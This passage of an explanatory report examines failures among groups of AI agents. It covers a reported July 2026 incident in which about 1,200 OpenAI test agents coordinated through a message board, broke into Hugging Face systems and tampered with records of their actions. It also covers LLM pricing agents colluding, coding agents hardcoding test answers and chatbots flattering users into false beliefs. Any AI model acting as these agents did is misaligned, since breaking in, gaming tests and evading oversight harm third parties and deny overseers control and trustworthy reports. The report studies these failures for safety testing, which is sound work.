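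The study therefore supports having someone review the work, but it is weak evidence that agents in ordinary teams multiply one another's errors 17-fold. Its teams were also far too small to show anything about a spreading threshold.

### Failures in simulated companies

Larger organisations divide authority and information as well as work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated company workflows and ran them 1,158 times with models from seven vendors:

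| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents grant one customer credits | The total exceeded the company's cap | 47 of 60 |
| One agent asks a specialist for data on someone's behalf | Restricted data reached a person not entitled to it | 70 of 90 |
| Sales notes turn into an email to the customer | The email misstated whether a discount had been approved or submitted | 38 of 150 |
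| An agent assigns a contract to a reviewer | The contract bypassed the reviewer who had the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |

The credits involve no false belief. Each payment was within the paying agent's own limit, and only the total broke the rule. The discount is closer to the spreading errors above, because no single agent invented the false approval and each passed on slightly less doubt than it had received. In one run, a finance manager said he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that qualification, the sales database listed the request as reviewed, and the customer received an email stating that the company had approved the discount.

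Later steps kept these errors from reaching the customer in 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared during a handoff. The workflow for restricted data had almost no such protection. The agent that relayed the specialist's answers passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures, and in all 90 runs the specialist never asked what the person was allowed to see.

Whether agents believed a claim also depended on who made it. In a fifth workflow, a colleague wrongly blamed a supplier for a technical failure. The reviewing agents publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern and in 20% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over them. In the vice-president runs, they also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the real cause. In a smaller experiment, power seemed to matter more than the title, but with 12 runs per condition the difference could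 be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues designed these workflows to expose such failures, so the rates don't estimate how often they will occur in real companies. The repairs are more informative. Passing on the original requester's permissions with the request stopped the disclosures in all 20 new runs, and an independent check of the evidence stopped the false blame in another 20. Across all five repaired workflows, the failures recurred in 3 of 100 runs, all misstated discounts. The researchers repaired the workflows without changing the models, but tested the repairs with only one model setup.

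### How one request for help reached 1,200 agents

In July 2026, beliefs spread through a much larger group of agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. About 1,200 of them began communicating, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems. Some agents also tampered with records of what they had done.

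Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident.

The exchange began with an agent whose task was impossible because the specified weakness could not reveal the string. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for software packages, and on the evening of 8 July it used that service to post a request for ideas. Other agents replied. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The number of agents had doubled about every half hour, but only 23 more joined in the next three hours. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches.

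On a message board, unlike in a private conversation, every message stays available to any agent that looks, including agents that start days later, so the number of contacts $k$ is the number of readers. With the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, an idea could keep spreading if each agent that adopted it posted a message that convinced just over one reader in 533.

One agent's discovery became common knowledge. Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested how to calculate the hidden strings without attacking anything. Another agent compared the method's result with a string it had retrieved and reported that they matched. After that, any reader could use the method without trusting the agent that had guessed it.

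Knowledge also outlasted the agents that produced it. About ten hours in, a new agent arrived with the founder's task and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent became an organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

The agents developed conventions, too. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent independently had the same idea about five hours later, and it caught on. The agents also adopted "hold" and "veto" messages for shared equipment. One agent that wanted to take over an absent agent's job first announced a countdown, following a precedent it had found on the board.

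### A false belief that nobody could check

The agents now had the strings and would have earned a perfect score by submitting them. They didn't, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read each agent's record and reject any string obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did no such check. But the founder's notes to its successor described the scorer as strict, and the successor organised hundreds of agents to get past it. This false belief led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

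Other false beliefs on the board didn't last, because agents could test them. Some agents thought that memory shortages were causing their software to restart, and others soon posted counterexamples. When one agent predicted the time of the next restart, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. Every agent could observe restarts, but none could report whether its answer had passed, because the scorer ran only after an agent had finished. The group therefore built on the one belief its members couldn't test. More agents would not have helped, especially as about 95% of those in the attack ran the same internal research model and were likely to read the paper in the same way.

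### How the agents reasoned about joining

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read data on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced it and posted the result. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
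|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to classifications that Wijk and colleagues didn't check closely, the agents mostly expected the attack to help with their tasks, and only a quarter had been told to join. Many knew that it was outside their instructions. One noted this and then continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

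Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Organisers looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. When one agent tried to delay such an experiment, another pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds.

At least one agent recognised another agent's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and declined to take part. Another kept attacking but refused to restart or delete the company's machines. Restraint could also spread through the board. When an agent asked for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first one obeyed. But no agent is known to have alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents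 that considered it.

### Three explanations for the attack

OpenAI blames impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. These causes explain different parts of what happened.

Faulty tasks only partly explain which agents went looking for help. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A task in that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside it. But if 20,000 agents had been spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, and only about 1,200 agents joined the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join.

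Training helps explain why agents thought of cheating and leaving messages. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program. It broke into the place where the program was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during training. Message boards first appeared in training in May, and the internal model learned while one existed. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

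On 8 May, before the board existed, an agent that needed files from the internet for its task tried and failed to get online through the package service. This shows that an agent could attempt a break-in without contact with other agents. A test of one copy with an impossible task could have revealed that tendency.

Contact between agents best explains the scale. Participation jumped within hours of one agent's discovery, and agents used passwords, tools and findings that others had posted. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Neither report describes rerunning the test with the tasks repaired or the channel closed, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when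 they have the instructions and software it uses in its products, both of which the July agents lacked.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which they estimate covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. OpenAI selected and supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they mark. They could not question the internal model, and their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone.

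There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of motives because they depend less on an AI agent's interpretation.

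In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described the evidence from deployed systems as limited. The July incident has since provided a large, well-documented case of agents damaging a real company, but it happened during a test with safeguards switched off. The failures that Ma and colleagues report are simulated. There is still little evidence about agents doing ordinary work for customers, and one incident can't show how often such failures happen.

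### Testing for spread before release

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test the rules for how agents interact as well as the models. A developer chooses which agents can see one another's messages, in what order they act and what they remember. It can vary these choices one at a time in a simulated group, find which one produces a harmful pattern, and change it before release. The board at OpenAI shows a limit of this approach, because the agents used a channel that nobody had designed for them.

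The spreading threshold allows a smaller test that needs only one agent and a message. Testers can measure how often the agent adopts a bad suggestion, $q$, and multiply by the number of agents that might read it, $k$. OpenAI's simulated message board, on which GPT-6 Astra never followed the improper instructions, is a test of this kind. By the rule of three, showing that $kq$ is below 1 takes about $3k$ runs in which the agent never adopts the suggestion. That is 15 runs for an agent with five contacts, 60 for one with 20, and about 1,600 for one on a board with 533 readers. Even then, $q$ may be higher in use than in the test, because a real agent may see hundreds of others already following the suggestion.

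## Collusion, conflict and congestion among many agents

A false belief that spreads through a group of agents begins with an agent's error, but a group can also do badly when every agent serves its user well, because each agent's result depends on what the others do. If $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all the others, the benefit to agent $i$'s user is $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$. A test of one copy holds $a_{-i}$ fixed, often by leaving out the other agents, and checks whether $a_i$ was a good choice. Every agent can pass this test while the group does badly, in which case a search for the faulty agent will find none.

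*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among multiple AI agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to coordinate their actions. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another by pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate where people rely on them to compete, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

### A thousand agents and a hundred slots

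Suppose a vaccination clinic offers 100 equally good time slots with ten places each, enough for the 1,000 people who each ask an agent to book a place. Every agent follows the same sensible rule of requesting the first slot that shows a free place. An agent tested alone gets a booking on its first request every time.

If 1,000 agents try to book the earliest of 100 ten-place slots at the same moment, ten succeed and 990 fail, while the other 99 slots stay empty. The 990 then request the second slot, and ten more succeed. Booking all 1,000 places this way takes 100 rounds and 50,500 requests.

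The agents do much better if each picks a free slot at random. A slot then receives ten requests on average, usually between 4 and 16, and only requests beyond the tenth fail. If $X$ is the number of requests a slot receives, the expected number of successful bookings in the first round is $100 \times \mathbb{E}[\min(X, 10)]$, or about 875.

| | Successful on the first request | Requests until everyone has a place |
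|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 agents, first free slot | 10 of 1,000 | 50,500 |
| 1,000 agents, random free slot | about 875 of 1,000 | about 1,200 |

The choice has to be truly random. A language model asked to pick a slot at random may favour certain slots, and copies with the same weights will favour the same ones. If half the agents chose the same five slots and the rest spread out evenly, only about 520 would succeed on the first request. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software draw the random number.

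Randomising works here because the users' interests don't clash. Suppose instead that each user has a 10% chance of being unable to attend any given slot. An agent can cut the risk of a missed vaccination to about 1% by booking two slots and cancelling one the evening before. One agent doing this takes only one extra place out of 1,000, but if they all do it, the first 500 agents fill the clinic and the other 500 users find no places until the night before. The users' interests now conflict, because each user gains from a double booking whatever the other agents do. The clinic can prevent double booking by allowing only one booking per person.

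Language-model agents have favoured each other in a simulated queue for a computer processor. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour part and a four-hour part. The processor was cheap for 20 hours and then cost five times as much, which none of them could afford. An agent that had just finished a part could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A used this option, always for C, and C often returned the favour. When the option was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B couldn't finish its job.

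Whether this was a failure depends on what the operator wants. If no agent had used the option, the three would have spent 18 cheap hours on their first parts, and none could have afforded the second. The alliance let two of the three finish but harmed B. A's choices were good for A and broke no rule, so testing A alone would have revealed nothing to correct.

### Why a seller might keep its price high

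Collusion between sellers is harder to explain, because a seller with a high price seems to invite its rival to undercut it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this with two simulated sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each product costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller can earn more in the current period by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. The table gives profits per period, with sales scaled so that the whole market has 100 potential buyers:

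| Prices | Each seller's profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 and 33.8 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains 7.4 in that period. If its rival responds with the competitive price, each seller earns 22.3 in the next period, 11.5 less than before the cut, so the loss outweighs the gain. A seller that expects this punishment therefore earns more by keeping its price at 1.92, even without an agreement. A test of a single pricing decision can't show whether 1.92 is too high, because that depends on how the rival responds.

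Calvano and colleagues let two programs discover this by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has proved in each situation. Here the situation $s$ was the pair of prices from the previous period and the action $a$ was the program's next price. With 15 possible prices, the table had $15^3 = 3{,}375$ entries. After each period, the program updated one of them:

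$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. At first the programs chose prices at random, and they relied more on the table over time.

Across the settings tested, the pricing programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old prices. The programs never exchanged messages, and their designers hadn't told them to collude.

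Pricing programs may charge high prices because they collude or because they haven't learned to price well. Calvano and colleagues tested which was happening by removing the conditions that punishment depends on. Programs that couldn't remember earlier prices, or that gave little weight to the future, priced close to the competitive level, which is good evidence that punishment sustained the high prices. In a typical setting the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, though their prices began to rise much earlier.

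### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 setting each seller's price. Every period, each agent saw its costs, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Each run lasted 300 periods.

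The researchers told all the agents to maximise long-run profit and varied only the closing sentences of that instruction. One version included the statement that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion or price wars. Prices were higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. With the second, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

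Agents with the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, so the difference didn't come from new information in the second version. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to, as agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

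Fish and colleagues also found that agents lowered their prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment. But the response was small. With the first version of the instructions, an agent followed a rival's cut of 0.10 with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, which would not make the price cut in the table above unprofitable. When the two versions competed, the agent with the second version earned more than its rival. The high prices, which buyers pay in either case, may therefore come more from caution than from an effective threat.

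The result also holds for models newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first version charged 1.79 on average. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a similar gap between the two versions with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but lower prices overall. The second version produced prices slightly below the competitive level, so a difference of a few words determined whether buyers overpaid.

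A merchant who tested a single pricing agent would have had little reason to suspect collusion. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the best of the models they tried at setting a monopolist's price with no rival present. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. They conclude that merchants who all act in good faith could still end up with collusive prices.

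### Warnings and other safeguards

Huang and colleagues also tested three sellers for signs of collusion. Their sellers had ten rounds, could send one another public messages, and offered identical goods that cost 10 to make. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. They ran five trials with each of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Collusive runs |
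|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

In all, 4 of 15 runs were collusive. Huang and colleagues suggest that the persona made collusion more common, but a gap of three collusive runs to none would arise by chance about one time in six. They also define collusion as requiring something that deters sellers from cutting prices, but they counted collusive runs by price alone.

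They conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these failures alone, and report that agents may continue to exploit a situation after a warning to behave fairly. The pricing trials don't test this, because none of the instructions contained a warning. Garra did test one, with seven runs of the two-seller market for each condition. The table shows results for the version of the instructions that led to higher prices, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

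| Change to the market | Average price on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Deduction from profits after sustained high prices | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning lowered prices but did not end the problem. The deduction worked better, although the agents were never told the rule behind it and saw only their reduced profits. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, partly because it also added ordinary competition. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few runs, but they suggest that changing the market works better than instructing the agents.

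### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading rules had already produced a bad joint result in a real market on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversee US share and futures trading, jointly reported in September that an investment firm had been selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

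The selling program's rule kept the seller's share of trading small, but it also made the program sell faster when volume rose. If volume rises from 50,000 to 150,000 contracts a minute, for example, a 9% rule raises sales from 4,500 to 13,500 a minute, even if nobody new wants to buy. The programs of high-speed trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

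CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the firm's order was legitimate and that most of it went through while prices were recovering. In a 2017 study of the trading records, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-speed traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and claimed that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin considered it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. Investigators disagreed about whom to blame even though they had detailed trading records. If the official account is right, the crash happened without any of the programs malfunctioning.

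### From laboratory games to real markets

The flash crash shows that such failures can happen outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how often pricing agents will collude. The simulated markets are simple, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. They have two or three sellers with stable costs and complete information about rivals' prices. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but remained substantial with three or four. A real seller may face dozens of rivals, and high prices can attract new ones.

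Other features of real markets could make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues let agents interact only through prices, but they point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded through other channels. Agents may also find new ways to cooperate. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents divided up the market in a game where companies choose how much of several goods to produce.

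The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Hammond and colleagues use as a case study of collusion. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that profit margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted pricing software, but only at those with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This pattern fits software that weakened competition better than software that simply helped each station price better. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and the software predates language models. Airlines including Delta have since adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but the evidence of collusion by language models still comes from simulations.

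### Testing the whole group

Testers can find some of these failures by running many agents together, but they have to measure the group's result as well as each agent's. In the clinic, they need to count the people without a booking. In a market, they need to work out the competitive price, because they can't interpret a price of 1.79 without it. They also need to vary the number of agents and their instructions, since changing a few words in the instructions can change the outcome.

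A test of group behavior yields one observation per run, even if the run has 1,000 agents and many responses. Five runs without collusion, as Huang and colleagues observed with their second set of instructions, rule out only collusion rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of groups fail takes 300 runs without a failure. With 1,000 agents and 300 periods in each run, that is 90 million responses.

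Few published tests attempt anything like this. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that most use closed, simplified environments. They also note that single-agent tests can't predict collusion or cascading failures.

Even a large test leaves out other companies' agents, which also affect the result. When Fish and colleagues paired pricing agents that had different instructions, the one told not to undermine profitability charged less than it did against a copy of itself. A company that tests its pricing agent against copies of that agent may therefore get a misleading answer, and it can't see its rivals' instructions.

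In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that how much testing is possible depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can test and change all of it. Companies that share a platform can agree on common rules, and the platform's operator could require joint tests. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, and some failures are outside any one organisation's control.

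Testers can reproduce the number of agents in a deployment more easily than the length of time they interact. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the two programs were still choosing prices almost entirely at random after 300 periods, so a test that stopped there would have given no sign of what they later learned. Language models reach high prices much faster, but agents that keep notes for months may develop habits that no 300-period run would reveal. Rivals will also replace their models during those months, so the group that the testers studied may no longer exist.

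## Feedback loops between deployed systems and their surroundings

A deployed system is in a feedback loop when its outputs change the inputs or training data it later receives. This can make a single system drift, even without other agents. Suppose a video service wants to recommend what people would choose for themselves, but its model recommends crime dramas one percentage point too often. People watch some of what the service recommends, and the service trains its next model on what they watched. The next model learns part of the excess as if it were the viewers' own taste, and then adds an error of its own.

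### How a small bias adds up

Let $e$ be the bias that a system adds in each round, and let $g$ be the share of the accumulated bias that returns in the next round. The bias after $n$ rounds, $b_n$, starts at $e$ and follows

$$b_{n+1} = e + g\,b_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_n = e\,(1+g+\dots+g^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}.$$

If a system adds a bias of $e$ each round and $g$ times the accumulated bias returns, the total tends to $e/(1-g)$ when $g$ is below 1. For example, if $e$ is 1%, the total settles at 2% when half the accumulated bias returns and at 10% when nine-tenths returns. If $g$ is exactly 1, the bias grows by $e$ every round. If $g$ is above 1, the bias grows faster and faster until something outside the formula stops it, such as crime dramas reaching 100% of recommendations.

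| Share that returns ($g$) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 15.9% | No limit |

A one-round test gives the same result in all four rows because it measures only $e$. When $g$ is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the final bias. Raising $g$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final bias to 20%. Halving $e$ halves the final bias, but cutting $g$ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces it to a fifth.

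### Within one task

The fastest loops run inside a single task, when a model makes an attempt, gets a score and tries again. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model revise 23 college application essays by real applicants while another copy judged them. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and scores from 1 to 10 under a fixed rubric, and the first copy revised the essay. Three human graders then scored each version under the same rubric.

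With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose well above the humans', and the humans thought the essays got worse in the last round. When GPT-3.5 marked each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its marks stayed close to the humans', so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not from a general tendency to mark generously.

The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was clear when the author and the judge saw the same earlier drafts, and it was wider when they saw three rounds of drafts instead of one. When one saw more of the history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the gap was smaller and the human marks rose in the later rounds.

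A loop can also do harm when the score is accurate but incomplete. In 2024, Alexander Pan and others found that a GPT-4 agent trying to increase engagement with its tweets made them more toxic. Wan, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four models in *LCO* (2026). They also gave the models tasks with simulated tools, where an agent might, for example, try to remove an item's protection so that it could delete the item.

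| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity rose | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 33.1% |

If toxicity drifted at random, it would rise in about half the runs, so the effect was weak for GPT-3.5 and strong for Llama. The tool figures are harder to interpret because some of the unsafe actions may be mistakes the agent would have made on its first attempt. Wan and colleagues reduced unsafe behaviour in the tool tasks to between 4% and 7% by having each model write its own safety rules before starting and then choose among several actions.

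Extra rounds of feedback don't reliably correct an agent's errors. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, the largest an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked, but the researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead stored the answers to the visible tests in 2,900 lines of code. The gap did not close as agents took more steps, and in several settings it grew.

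An agent can also fail the hidden tests because combining features is hard, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at the visible tests would think the programs were finished.

### When a chatbot agrees with its user

A conversation is also a feedback loop, because what a user says next depends partly on the chatbot's last reply. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round she voices one of them, with probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5, and then reports to her. An impartial chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering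 chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make it up. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' theorem.

Each report from the chatbot multiplies the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a user who starts undecided becomes 99% sure of the claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. With a chatbot that always flatters, one report in favour of the false claim makes her 60% confident in it, so she is 60% likely to voice it again and receive another supporting report. In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, about half of this chatbot's users became 99% sure of the false claim.

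False reports could mislead a user even without flattery, so the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled fewer users than the flattering chatbot did at every rate of fabrication, so some of the harm comes from the feedback loop rather than from false reports alone.

Restricting a chatbot to true evidence and warning users about flattery both reduced false beliefs, but neither solved the problem. A chatbot that reports only true evidence can still choose the piece that suits the user. Warned users quickly recognised a chatbot that flattered most of the time, but chatbots that flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled more of them than an impartial one did. Among warned users, chatbots that selected true evidence misled more people than those that invented it, probably because their flattery was harder to recognise.

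The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. Someone who talks to friends or reads a newspaper is better protected, although some people who are harmed in this way withdraw from others. Chandra and colleagues also mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to believe them.

Real conversations show the same pattern, though they can't establish what caused it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery, and in 21%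 the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About 16% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

Many of the 19 users came from a support group, and the study excluded logs that showed no delusions, so it has no comparison with similar people who came to no harm. People who are already deluded may also be more likely to have long, affectionate conversations with a chatbot. The simulation shows that flattery can produce such a spiral, and flattery appears in the logs of real ones, but neither source gives a value of $g$ for real users. Replaying past conversations can't supply it either, because deployment simulation generates only the next reply, not the user's response to it.

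### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Loops can also run through training, when a company uses people's reactions to one version of a model to train the next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this problem in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

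OpenAI trains a model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

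Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and people seemed to like it in a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured flattery. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, and some said it "felt" slightly off, though flattery wasn't among the things they were checking. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

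The A/B test of the GPT‑4o update was misleading, despite having a control group, because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like a reply that encourages him to quit his job, then regret following it a month later, after the trial has ended.

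OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed, so the evidence that user ratings caused the flattery is incomplete. The company reversed the update within days, so the loop had little time to repeat. A weaker bias might have lasted until the next round of training, which would have used ratings from people who had grown used to flattery. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release, even when users like the new version.

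Companies train chatbots repeatedly to be more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes improving a chatbot with millions of users over 15 rounds. Engagement grew strongly in the nine months after launch, and violations of instructions fell by 78%. These results don't show whether bias also built up. If each round had added a bias of 1% and nine-tenths of the accumulated bias had carried over to the next round, the total after 15 rounds would be 7.9%. The engagement figures would look just as good if users enjoyed the bias.

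### Forecasts that change what they forecast

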